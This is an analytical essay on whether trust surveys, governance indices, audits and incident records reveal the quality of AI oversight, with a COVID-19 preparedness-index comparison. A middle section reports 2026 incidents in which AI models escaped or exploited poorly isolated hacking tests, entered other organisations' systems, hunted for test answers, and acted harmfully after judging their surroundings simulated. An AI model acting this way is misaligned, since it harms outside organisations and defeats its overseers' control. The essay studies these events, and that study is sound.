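People do respond to quality when somebody tells them about it. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 American patients 16 pairs of labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat, and asked which device in each pair they would trust more. The table shows how much each piece of information raised the probability that they trusted a device.

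| Information on the label | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A regulator has approved the device | 19.3 |
| Accuracy is high, not low | 16.6 |
| A doctor or other health care provider checks the results | 15.5 |
| Outside validation, not only internal | 2.8 |
| Safety audits are proactive, not reactive | 0.1 |

Patients preferred accurate devices, but a mention of regulatory approval had about as much effect as high accuracy. They would therefore have trusted an inaccurate device with approval about as much as an accurate one whose label did not mention approval. Relying on approval is sensible if the regulator approves only good devices, but the patients had no information about whether it did.

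The last row is the most relevant to oversight. Whether a company looked for faults or waited for them to appear had no detectable effect on trust, though the two approaches are very different in practice. Patients may not have understood the difference, or may have thought it minor beside the other information. The general public would probably not do better, since these patients were volunteers from a health research registry and 78 per cent had at least a bachelor's degree. Patients who were better at reading health information responded about twice as strongly to accuracy as the others, but they also responded nearly twice as strongly to a mention of approval.

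In other cases, people respond to something that only looks like evidence. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Adding references raised trust in the answers, and it made no difference whether the references were valid or made up by the AI, even though participants could have clicked the links to check. Highlighting passages the AI was uncertain about lowered trust, even when the display also highlighted passages it was confident about.

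A regulator could similarly lose trust by publishing its doubts and failures, or gain it by publishing an impressive but empty report. The parallel is loose, because participants had little reason to check references for questions a researcher had chosen, and people with a sick child might check more carefully.

Even an accurate warning may have little effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with an AI system that tended to flatter them, and some of them saw a label warning of this. The warning lowered trust in the system's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the warning would trust the system's morals less than a random person who did not in 55 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent if the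 warning had no effect. The warning also did little to reduce the influence of the AI's advice, so a survey taken afterwards would have recorded slightly lower trust among people who relied on the system about as much as before.

Practice with a system seems to help people judge how much to trust it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach had people make predictions with help from a model. Participants' trust depended on both the accuracy the researchers announced and the accuracy participants observed. But they repeatedly learned whether the model had been right, while citizens get no such feedback on an AI regulator because it succeeds mostly by preventing accidents.

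These experiments can't supply the percentages for the calculation about majority trust, but they suggest that the figures for good and bad oversight are closer to 70 and 60 than to 80 and 20. A better test would vary the quality of the oversight. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* proposes a similar test for AI systems, in which researchers would give people different amounts of information about a system's audits and history, then see whether they notice when the system gets worse. The same design could compare an invented regulator that finds and publishes many faults with one that inspects nothing and reports no problems. If people trusted the second one more, high trust in a real regulator would not reassure us that its oversight was working.

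### Public opinion beside GIRAI's ranks

A rougher test uses data from real countries. For each country, the table shows the share of people in Gillespie and colleagues' study who consider present AI laws adequate, and the GIRAI rank that Adeleke and colleagues calculated.

| Country | Consider present laws adequate | GIRAI rank (of 135) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 73% | 46 |
| Nigeria | 70% | 38 |
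| China | 69% | 42 |
| Brazil | 54% | 11 |
| Norway | 51% | 1 |
| Germany | 33% | 6 |
| United States | 29% | 27 |
| New Zealand | 23% | 39 |

Nigeria and New Zealand have almost the same rank, yet Nigerians are three times as likely to consider their laws adequate. Germany ranks 40 places above India but has less than half India's level of satisfaction. Some of the ranks are shaky, especially China's, but no reasonable change to GIRAI's weights would make the ranks match the survey results.

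Eight countries could be a misleading selection, so this comparison uses all 42 that appear in both sources. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the countries, is −0.36, so countries with better GIRAI ranks tend to have less satisfied citizens. But that result depends on the six countries with the highest satisfaction: India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. Unrepresentative samples or respondents' habit of agreeing may have inflated their figures. Without these six, the correlation is −0.06, which is practically no relation.

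The easiest explanation is that most people don't know the laws they are judging. The public may also be right to disagree with GIRAI, because the index gives a country points for documents and workshops, and Germans may have noticed that these don't protect them. Different standards could produce the same pattern, since a public that worries about AI will push its government to pass more laws and may still think them too weak. Timing explains little, because although GIRAI's evidence runs eight months past the end of the survey, few countries changed their rules enough in that time to alter the overall pattern.

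Agreement between the two sources would have been only moderately reassuring. Suppose that each correctly classifies a country's oversight 60 per cent of the time, that half of all countries have effective oversight, and that the two make their mistakes independently. When both rate a country as effective, they are right with a probability of

0.6 × 0.6 ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 69 per cent.

If the two sources always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 60 per cent. Shared mistakes are quite likely. *Beyond the machine* proposes that people's trust in AI partly reflects their confidence in institutions generally, and part of the GIRAI score comes from general conditions such as the rule of law. A well-run country could therefore do well on both without ever inspecting an AI system. Since neither source is a proven standard, the comparison can't show which of them is wrong about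 Germany or India.

### Why trust might matter anyway

Some people will reply that public trust matters regardless of whether it reflects the quality of oversight. In a democracy, an authority needs the consent of the people it governs, and low trust may be a sign that it lacks this consent. Trust may also help oversight work, because people are more willing to follow rules and share information when they trust whoever is in charge.

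The psychologist Tom Tyler found evidence for the link between trust and compliance in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police, the courts and their own behaviour, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed laws, such as those against speeding and littering. Their views of legitimacy depended more on whether the authorities treated them fairly than on whether they got the result they wanted. Trust may have helped some countries contain COVID-19 in a similar way.

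Some evidence suggests a similar link for AI. Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate what predicts trust in AI systems. The strongest predictor was satisfaction with present safeguards combined with confidence in the organisations that use AI, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for worries about risks. Trust in turn predicted whether people accepted AI (0.43). But the researchers surveyed each person only once, so we can't tell from the model what causes what. People who enjoy using AI may simply assume that somebody has made it safe.

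Concern for legitimacy is a good reason to run trust surveys. A government should want to know that two thirds of its citizens have little confidence in its AI policy, even if those citizens are mistaken. But a survey measures only whether people accept an authority, and they may accept one that breaks its own rules or reject one that treats everyone fairly.

The argument that public trust improves compliance is weaker for AI than for speeding or vaccination, because the rules apply mainly to developers and the organisations that use their systems. A company decides whether to report an incident based on the likely penalty and how it expects the regulator to use the report, and public opinion affects that decision only indirectly. Public trust matters more for complaints, since a patient or job applicant who considers the regulator useless won't bother to complain.

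Trust also helps only if the regulator does its job. In the welfare example, people who trust the system will not appeal a wrong refusal. The ministry can then cite both the low number of complaints and the high level of trust as evidence that the system works.

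## Whether scores have predicted what happened

To find out whether high scorers on an index do better when something goes wrong, we need an event that hits many countries or companies soon after they are scored. Checking the index's data, raters and weights can't show this. COVID-19 was such an event for the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published in October 2019, about two months before China reported the first cases. They had worked with the Economist Intelligence Unit to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics.

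The United States ranked first with 83.5 points and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, according to the commentary *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* New Zealand scored 54.0, below Brazil. Within months, researchers reported that countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates.

### Why prepared countries seemed to do worse

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared both scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the Global Health Security Index, so higher scores went with slightly more deaths. It was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment launched by the World Health Organization (WHO). The two measures correlated at 0.82 with each other, which many people would have taken as a sign that both were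 valid. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reported a similarly negative result for the index among the mostly rich members of the OECD.

Age is part of the explanation. COVID-19 killed mostly old people, and rich countries tend to have both high scores and old populations. When Haider and colleagues included the share of people aged 65 and above in their model, neither measure significantly predicted deaths.

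Differences in how countries count deaths explain more of why better-prepared countries reported higher death rates. Suppose a well-prepared country has 1,000 deaths per million people and records 90 per cent of them, while a badly prepared country has 2,000 and records 10 per cent. The official figures are 900 and 200, so the well-prepared country appears to have more than four times as many deaths per million when it actually has half as many. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that better-prepared countries reported infections and deaths more completely. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* attributes the higher reported death rates in better-prepared countries largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

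The date of the comparison also affected the result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

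### Correcting for age and missing deaths

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both age and counting in 183 countries. Instead of reported deaths they used excess deaths, which are deaths beyond the number expected in normal times. They then divided each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had at American death rates for each age group:

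ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at age i × number of people aged i).

Suppose two countries of equal size, one with an older population than the other, each have 20,000 excess deaths. At American death rates, the older country would have had 40,000 and the younger one 10,000. The ratios of actual to expected deaths are 0.5 and 2, so the older country did four times as well, although the raw death rates are identical.

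The table shows how the correlation between index scores and deaths changed with the method. If preparedness helps, it should be negative.

| Study | Deaths counted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Reported, to July 2020 | 0.31 |
| Goldschmidt (Europe only) | COVID-19 deaths, early in the pandemic | 0.52 |
| Goldschmidt (Europe only) | COVID-19 deaths, to July 2021 | −0.55 |
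| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess, to the end of 2021 | 0.11 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess, adjusted for age | −0.39 |

Ledesma and colleagues' corrected figure is the best evidence that the index had some predictive validity, but it depends heavily on who estimated the deaths. The figure uses estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre. When Ledesma and colleagues switched to estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, the link with the overall score disappeared. For countries with low scores, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as the WHO's.

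Ledesma and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that the other two sources rely too much on official counts. They cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many deaths as officials had reported. But many countries have no reliable death records, so all three teams filled the gaps with statistical models. Whether the index predicted deaths worldwide therefore depends on which model is right about those countries.

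Wealth may also account for some of the link. After the researchers allowed for income, the p-value (the probability of finding a link at least this strong if none existed) was 0.0015. This missed their cut-off of 0.0009, which they had set low because they were testing 57 measures at once. That cut-off is arguably too strict for the overall score, which was their main test, but their conclusion that preparedness efforts "are effective in reducing mortality" is still stronger than the result justifies. Three of the eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-founded the index, though the team did publish the results that went against it.

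The index's "risk environment" category, which covers general conditions such as political stability and infrastructure, predicted deaths better than the categories that deal specifically with epidemics. Its correlation with age-adjusted deaths was −0.59, compared with −0.25 for detecting outbreaks and −0.34 for responding to them. It was also the only category that still predicted fewer deaths with the other two sets of estimates. One indicator within it, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60. Squaring the correlations shows that this indicator alone accounted for 36% of the variation in deaths, compared with 15% for the whole index.

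The same could easily happen with an AI index. Nearly a third of a country's GIRAI score comes from general conditions such as the rule of law. If countries with high scores turn out to have fewer AI harms, somebody should check whether their AI policies predict this better than the rule of law does.

Even a valid index can be badly wrong about particular countries. Ledesma and colleagues found that the United States, which still had the highest score in the 2021 edition, came 41st among 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted deaths, while New Zealand was among the best four. New Zealand may be a special case because an island can close its borders fairly easily whatever its score. According to a briefing from PHCC, a New Zealand public health organisation, the scores strongly predicted age-adjusted deaths in non-island countries but had no meaningful relation to them in island countries.

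### When trust predicted infections

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared preparedness measures with surveys of trust in 177 countries. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died, which a death rate combines. After adjusting for conditions such as age, income, altitude and season, they found no meaningful link between the preparedness indices and either outcome.

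This conflicts with Ledesma and colleagues' finding, although both teams used IHME's estimates. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for more background conditions. They also looked for a link with each outcome separately, and two weak links are harder to detect than their combined effect on deaths. The disagreement is another reason to think the index had at most modest predictive power.

Trust surveys did better at predicting infections. Countries where more people said that "most people can be trusted" had fewer infections, and so did countries where more people had confidence in the government. Trust in other people accounted for 16.5 per cent of the variation in infection rates, and trust in government for 7.4 per cent. Bollyky and colleagues calculate that, if trust caused the difference, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about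 40 per cent of infections, compared with 13 per cent for trust in government. Neither kind of trust was related to the share of infected people who died.

A trust survey can therefore help predict an outcome, probably because infections depended heavily on what ordinary people did. Where trust was higher, more people got vaccinated, at least in the richer countries that had enough vaccine. But the surveys didn't necessarily measure the quality of health ministries, since the better predictor was a question about other people that doesn't mention the government.

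There are also reasons to doubt that trust was the cause. The surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after seeing how their government handled the virus, and success may have raised their trust. Trust in other people also tends to be higher where corruption and inequality are lower. Bollyky and colleagues warn that their study was not designed to establish causes.

A trust survey might predict whether people stop using a faulty AI system after a warning. But most AI rules apply to companies, and a trust survey is unlikely to predict whether a company keeps a dangerous test isolated from the internet.

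### The incidents of summer 2026

No event as large as a pandemic has tested an AI index, but a series of incidents in 2026 allows a rough comparison. On 7 July, the Future of Life Institute published its AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade nine companies. By the end of September, the four highest-ranked companies had disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests.

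In the first case, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. No one outside OpenAI yet knew whose models were involved. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models had escaped the isolated test environment and searched for the answers to the test.

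Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its test runs and on 30 July disclosed three incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reported that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed the incidents at the time. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. One outside partner had built all the tests involved.

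Meta's case came out through the press. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited people familiar with the matter, and Meta then confirmed the incident. Irregular, the firm that ran the test, said the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September, Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that three companies were involved.

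The four companies averaged 2.07 in the AI Safety Index, compared with 0.64 for the other five. The number of incidents a company discloses depends on much more than how safely it works. Treating the disclosures as a complete list of failures, and concluding that a high score is a sign of danger, would repeat the mistake of the early COVID-19 studies.

The other five companies may have had similar incidents without noticing. Anthropic did not know about its January case for more than six months.

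### Capability, testing and disclosure

A model has to be good at hacking to break into a well-defended system. OpenAI's models found a previously unknown software flaw, and a weaker model would probably have stayed inside the test environment. The companies at the top of the AI Safety Index also build some of the most capable models, so capability alone could explain why they had these incidents. If it does, lower-ranked companies should start to have such incidents as their models catch up, unless they isolate their tests better.

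Capability can't fully explain the incidents, because in Anthropic's and Meta's cases somebody had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out. One of Anthropic's incidents also involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which was months older than the models in the OpenAI case.

The number of incidents also depends on how much a company tests, since a company that never tests its models' hacking abilities can't have an incident during such a test. Yet the Future of Life Institute's index rewards testing, the activity during which these incidents happened. It gives companies credit for testing dangerous abilities, for drawing out a model's full abilities in those tests, and for letting outsiders test models before release. It ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment partly because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests.

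Anthropic's figures show how much the number of tests can affect the number of incidents. The three incidents it disclosed in July involved six test runs out of about 141,000, or roughly one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that had made 1,000 such runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of an incident. The risk was probably concentrated in the badly configured tests, so the rate can't simply be applied to other companies. But without knowing how many tests each company ran, nobody can tell which had the most incidents per test.

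Letting outsiders test a model can also raise a company's incident count. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported after an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing. A company that gave no outside body access to its models would have avoided that report.

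Finally, somebody has to find an incident and make it public. The number that the public hears about is

disclosed incidents = test runs × incidents per run × share found × share disclosed.

The table applies this to two invented companies.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Incidents per run | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Actual incidents | 4 | 4 |
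| Share found | 75% | 25% |
| Share of those disclosed | 100% | 50% |
| **Disclosed incidents, on average** | **3** | **0.5** |

The public hears about six times as many incidents at the careful company, even though the careless one is ten times as dangerous per test. Well-prepared countries looked worse in early COVID-19 data for a similar reason.

How each case became public slightly supports the index's grades for information sharing, though a few cases can't validate them. Anthropic, which has the highest grade in that domain, a B+, searched its own records and published what it found. Meta has a D+, and journalists reported its incident first. But Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI, with a B-, identified its models only after the victim had gone public.

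Early accounts of the incidents also needed correcting, as early death counts did. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. In its own case, OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A comparison based on what the public knew in August could therefore look quite different a year later.

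### Should the index have given a warning?

None of this excuses the four companies. A company that tests how well its models can hack has to isolate those tests, and the more it tests, the more this matters. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) similarly warned Meta in a letter that running unreleased models internally can be risky, even if only for testing. A user might reasonably expect an index of safety practices to identify companies that isolate their tests poorly.

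The index can be defended only in part by saying that it measures practices rather than incidents, because one of its new indicators covers major safety incidents. But the institute's evidence ran only to 3 June, before the events at OpenAI. The reviewers also couldn't have considered Anthropic's January incident, because nobody had discovered it yet.

The 37 indicators also barely cover the practice that failed, and none is devoted to whether a company keeps its tests isolated from the internet. The closest are one on how companies monitor and control models during internal use and another that covers containment in their published safety frameworks. A company could do well on nearly all the others and still have left a test environment connected.

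The detailed results were more useful than the ranking. Internal monitoring falls under existential safety, a domain in which none of the four companies scored above a D+. The institute also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before doing so widely. Neither the grades nor the advice was a forecast, since the domain covers many other things and every company did badly in it. Still, readers of the full report had less reason to be surprised than readers who knew only that these companies ranked highest.

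It would also be unfair to expect outside academics, who worked mostly from published documents, to predict what the companies themselves missed. Anthropic can test its models however it likes and read their reasoning, yet it says its pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour this serious. It had never tried a hacking test that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

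The incidents therefore suggest that a top rank on the index doesn't mean a company has its risks under control, though that is a common reading. The institute's own grades never supported that reading, because the best company got only a C+. The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether the companies are in the right order. Anthropic could have more incidents than Mistral because its models are more capable and it tests them more, even if it would be safer with the same model and the same number of tests.

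### Nine companies and a fairer test

If the other five companies really had no such incidents, this would look like strong evidence of a link between rank and incidents. There are 126 ways to choose four companies out of nine, so if the four companies with incidents were determined at random, the chance that they would be exactly the top four is 1 in 126.

But the calculation treats the four cases as independent. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents stemmed from the same fault in a test environment, and Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure. Part of the pattern may reflect only which companies used the same testing partner and which responded to that disclosure.

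Nine companies are also too few to detect anything but a very strong link. A correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, whereas with 183 countries 0.15 is enough. Ledesma and colleagues' corrected correlation of −0.39 would not have been significant in a sample the size of the AI Safety Index. Even if every company published complete records of its tests, one summer's incidents could not show whether the ranking is a moderately good predictor.

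A fairer test would put every company's models through the same scenario, so that differences in how much companies test and disclose would not affect the results. Anthropic has run a similar test on its own models. In a simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Outside testers could run the same simulation on models from all nine companies and count attempts as well as successes, so that a model would not look safe just because it was bad at hacking.

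Such a test might not show how models behave in a real system, because Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The results also suggest that a single score per company is too coarse to predict this kind of incident, because models from the same company differed by about 50 percentage points.

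## Direct evidence from inspections, audits and incident reports

Running the same test on all nine companies' models would show how the models behave, but not whether the people overseeing them would notice a problem and act. Governments often don't know this either. Horton (2026) reports in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* that the institute, a British research body, found the UK government still lacked ways to measure whether its AI oversight was working.

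Some direct evidence exists in regulators' case files, auditors' findings, incident reports and studies of what changed after a rule took effect. Index makers could check their scores against it, but each source can also mislead.

### Enforcement records

Investigations, orders and fines are the clearest evidence that someone is applying a rule. For the largest AI models, the main place to look for it is the European Commission, whose AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), the office can demand information, get access to models for evaluation, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can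 now inspect AI models, block market access*).

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received them. Providers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions, including whether their models run in environments they can't break out of. The AI Safety Index barely covers this practice. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily after their models broke into other organisations' systems in the summer. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and demanded more, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

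Early in December, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Four months is too short a time to judge a regulator by its fines. An index that counted them would give the Commission 0 for these cases, the same score it would get if the AI Office had ignored the incidents.

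The number of cases also depends on a regulator's staffing and legal authority. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The AI Act also exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents because they happened during testing. If those lawyers are right, the lack of a fine would reflect a gap in the law and be little evidence of how well regulators enforce it.

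Complaints and official reviews can miss possible violations, as they did in New York City. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to publish a summary. In two years, the city department in charge received two complaints, and it found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies. When the New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies for *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), they found at least 17 possible violations.

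For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. The students found published audits from only 18. But the law leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether their software counts as an automated hiring tool, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 broke it.

Large fines can also be misleading. In 2022 the French data protection authority fined Clearview AI, which sells a facial recognition service built on photos from the internet, €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting images of people in France. The following year the authority added €5.2 million. Anyone who counted fines as successes would include the second one, even though the authority imposed it because the company had not shown that it had obeyed the order.

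A more useful record would show how many firms the regulator inspected, how it chose them, how many broke the rules and how many then changed their conduct. Two regulators might each fine 10 firms, one out of 12 offenders and the other out of 100, and only inspections of randomly chosen firms would reveal the difference.

### Audits and tests

Audits can uncover problems that nobody has complained about. They contribute more to oversight when the auditor can demand access and someone has to act on the findings.

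Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But the institute can't compel companies to share their models, so it depends on their goodwill.

In a report of 13 July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the UK government's testing of AI models leaves a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute praised the government testers' technical skill but found their work disconnected from regulatory action. It called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for a model's release and intervene when somebody identifies harm.

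The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when the government's testers and a company disagree about safety. An index that gives credit for outside testing can easily miss the second problem, because a company can let the testers in, disagree with them and release the model anyway.

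| Who examines the system | Can they demand access? | Who has to act on a bad result? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Nobody |
| European Commission | Yes, since August 2026 | The developer, if the Commission orders it |
| A firm the developer hires | Only as far as the contract allows | Usually the developer decides |
| A customer | Only as far as the contract allows | The customer can stop using the system |

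Some contracts forbid customers from testing a product. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe an AI start-up that offered a prominent law school a licence forbidding any "test or review" of its product. The school had experts on AI governance and a standing AI committee, but got the clause removed only in last-minute negotiations. A less careful customer might have signed. US federal agencies have more protection because government policy requires them to monitor their AI systems' performance and avoid contracts that would prevent such monitoring.

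Voluntary audits also give a skewed picture of an industry, because companies that expect to fail have the most reason to refuse. Suppose that five of ten developers would pass a test, but only four agree to take it, and three of those pass. The published pass rate would be 75 per cent, even though only 50 per cent of the developers would pass.

To improve the quality of outside evaluators, the European Commission's AI Office is developing a system for scoring their qualifications and independence, including whether they are free from the developer's financial and managerial influence. In July it discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It chose the participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some will probably be scored under the system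 they commented on. The AI Office needs their expertise, but it should be wary of letting them soften the criteria for independence.

Even an independent evaluator provides little protection if the developer ignores the findings. An index could therefore record how many serious faults outside testers found and what share the developer fixed before release. Few companies publish these figures today, but a regulator with access to the test reports could collect them without revealing the details of any fault.

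### Incident reports

Incident reports come closer to measuring harm, but laws differ on what counts as an incident. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

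If a model breaks into a company's servers but injures nobody, the incident would therefore often fall outside the Californian definition. The EU's rules for the most powerful models are broader, and the accompanying code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The same event could therefore appear in the EU's records but not in California's.

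Outsiders will also see little of either record. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its emergency office must publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The AI Act contains a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. But Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) says that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those embedded in products. A low number of reports about such systems in 2026 would therefore not be evidence of how safe they are.

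Public incident databases fill part of the gap. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, where human editors review each case, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's monitor, which collects cases automatically from news in many languages, recorded 435 in January 2026. Both depend heavily on journalists, and the AI Incident Database is skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases, so it is more likely to miss harms that get little publicity, such as a wrongly refused loan.

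The 55 per cent rise in the AI Incident Database's count doesn't show that AI became more dangerous. The table takes a hypothetical year with 200 reported incidents and shows four ways the number could reach 300 the next year.

| | Uses of AI (millions) | Incidents per million uses | Actual incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
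| AI is more dangerous | 100 | 15 | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
| People use AI more | 150 | 10 | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
| People report more | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| All three change | 150 | 5 | 750 | 40% | 300 |

In the last row, each use is half as dangerous and total incidents fall by a quarter, but reports rise by half. A researcher can tell these cases apart only with separate evidence about how much people use AI and how many incidents go unreported.

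Comparing two databases can help estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose one lists 300 incidents, another lists 400, and 60 appear in both. The second database then contains 20 per cent of the incidents in the first. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is about 400 ÷ 0.2 = 2,000. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other, which is doubtful when both rely on the news. Widely reported incidents would appear in both, so the true total would probably be higher than 2,000.

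Surveys of organisations avoid some of the media's bias. In a survey for Stanford HAI, 8 per cent of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent, and the share with one or two fell from 42 to 29 per cent. That suggests a real increase, although the remaining group, which presumably includes organisations with more than five, shrank from 28 to 21 per cent. Companies may also have become better at noticing incidents.

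### Before-and-after comparisons

None of these records can show what would have happened without a rule. If a rule starts in one place before another, researchers can estimate this with difference-in-differences. They measure the change where the rule applies and subtract the change where it doesn't.

Suppose one state begins to require safety checks on AI systems and a neighbouring state does not. The table shows harmful errors per million uses.

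| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the rule | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| State without it | 18 | 16 | −2 |

The estimated effect is −6 − (−2) = −4. The neighbour's improvement is used to estimate how much would have changed without the rule, for example because models got better. The estimate is valid only if both states would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers usually check whether the states followed similar trends in earlier years, and they can repeat the comparison when the second state adopts the rule.

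The method can give the wrong answer if the rule also changes reporting. Suppose the new rule raises the share of errors that companies report from 20 to 60 per cent. Reported errors in the first state would rise from 4 to 8.4 per million uses, while the neighbour's would fall from 3.6 to 3.2. The estimated effect would be 4.4 − (−0.4) = +4.8, and a researcher would conclude that a successful rule had done harm. Studies of reporting rules therefore need a measure that is recorded the same way before and after the rule, such as hospital records or successful appeals against automated decisions.

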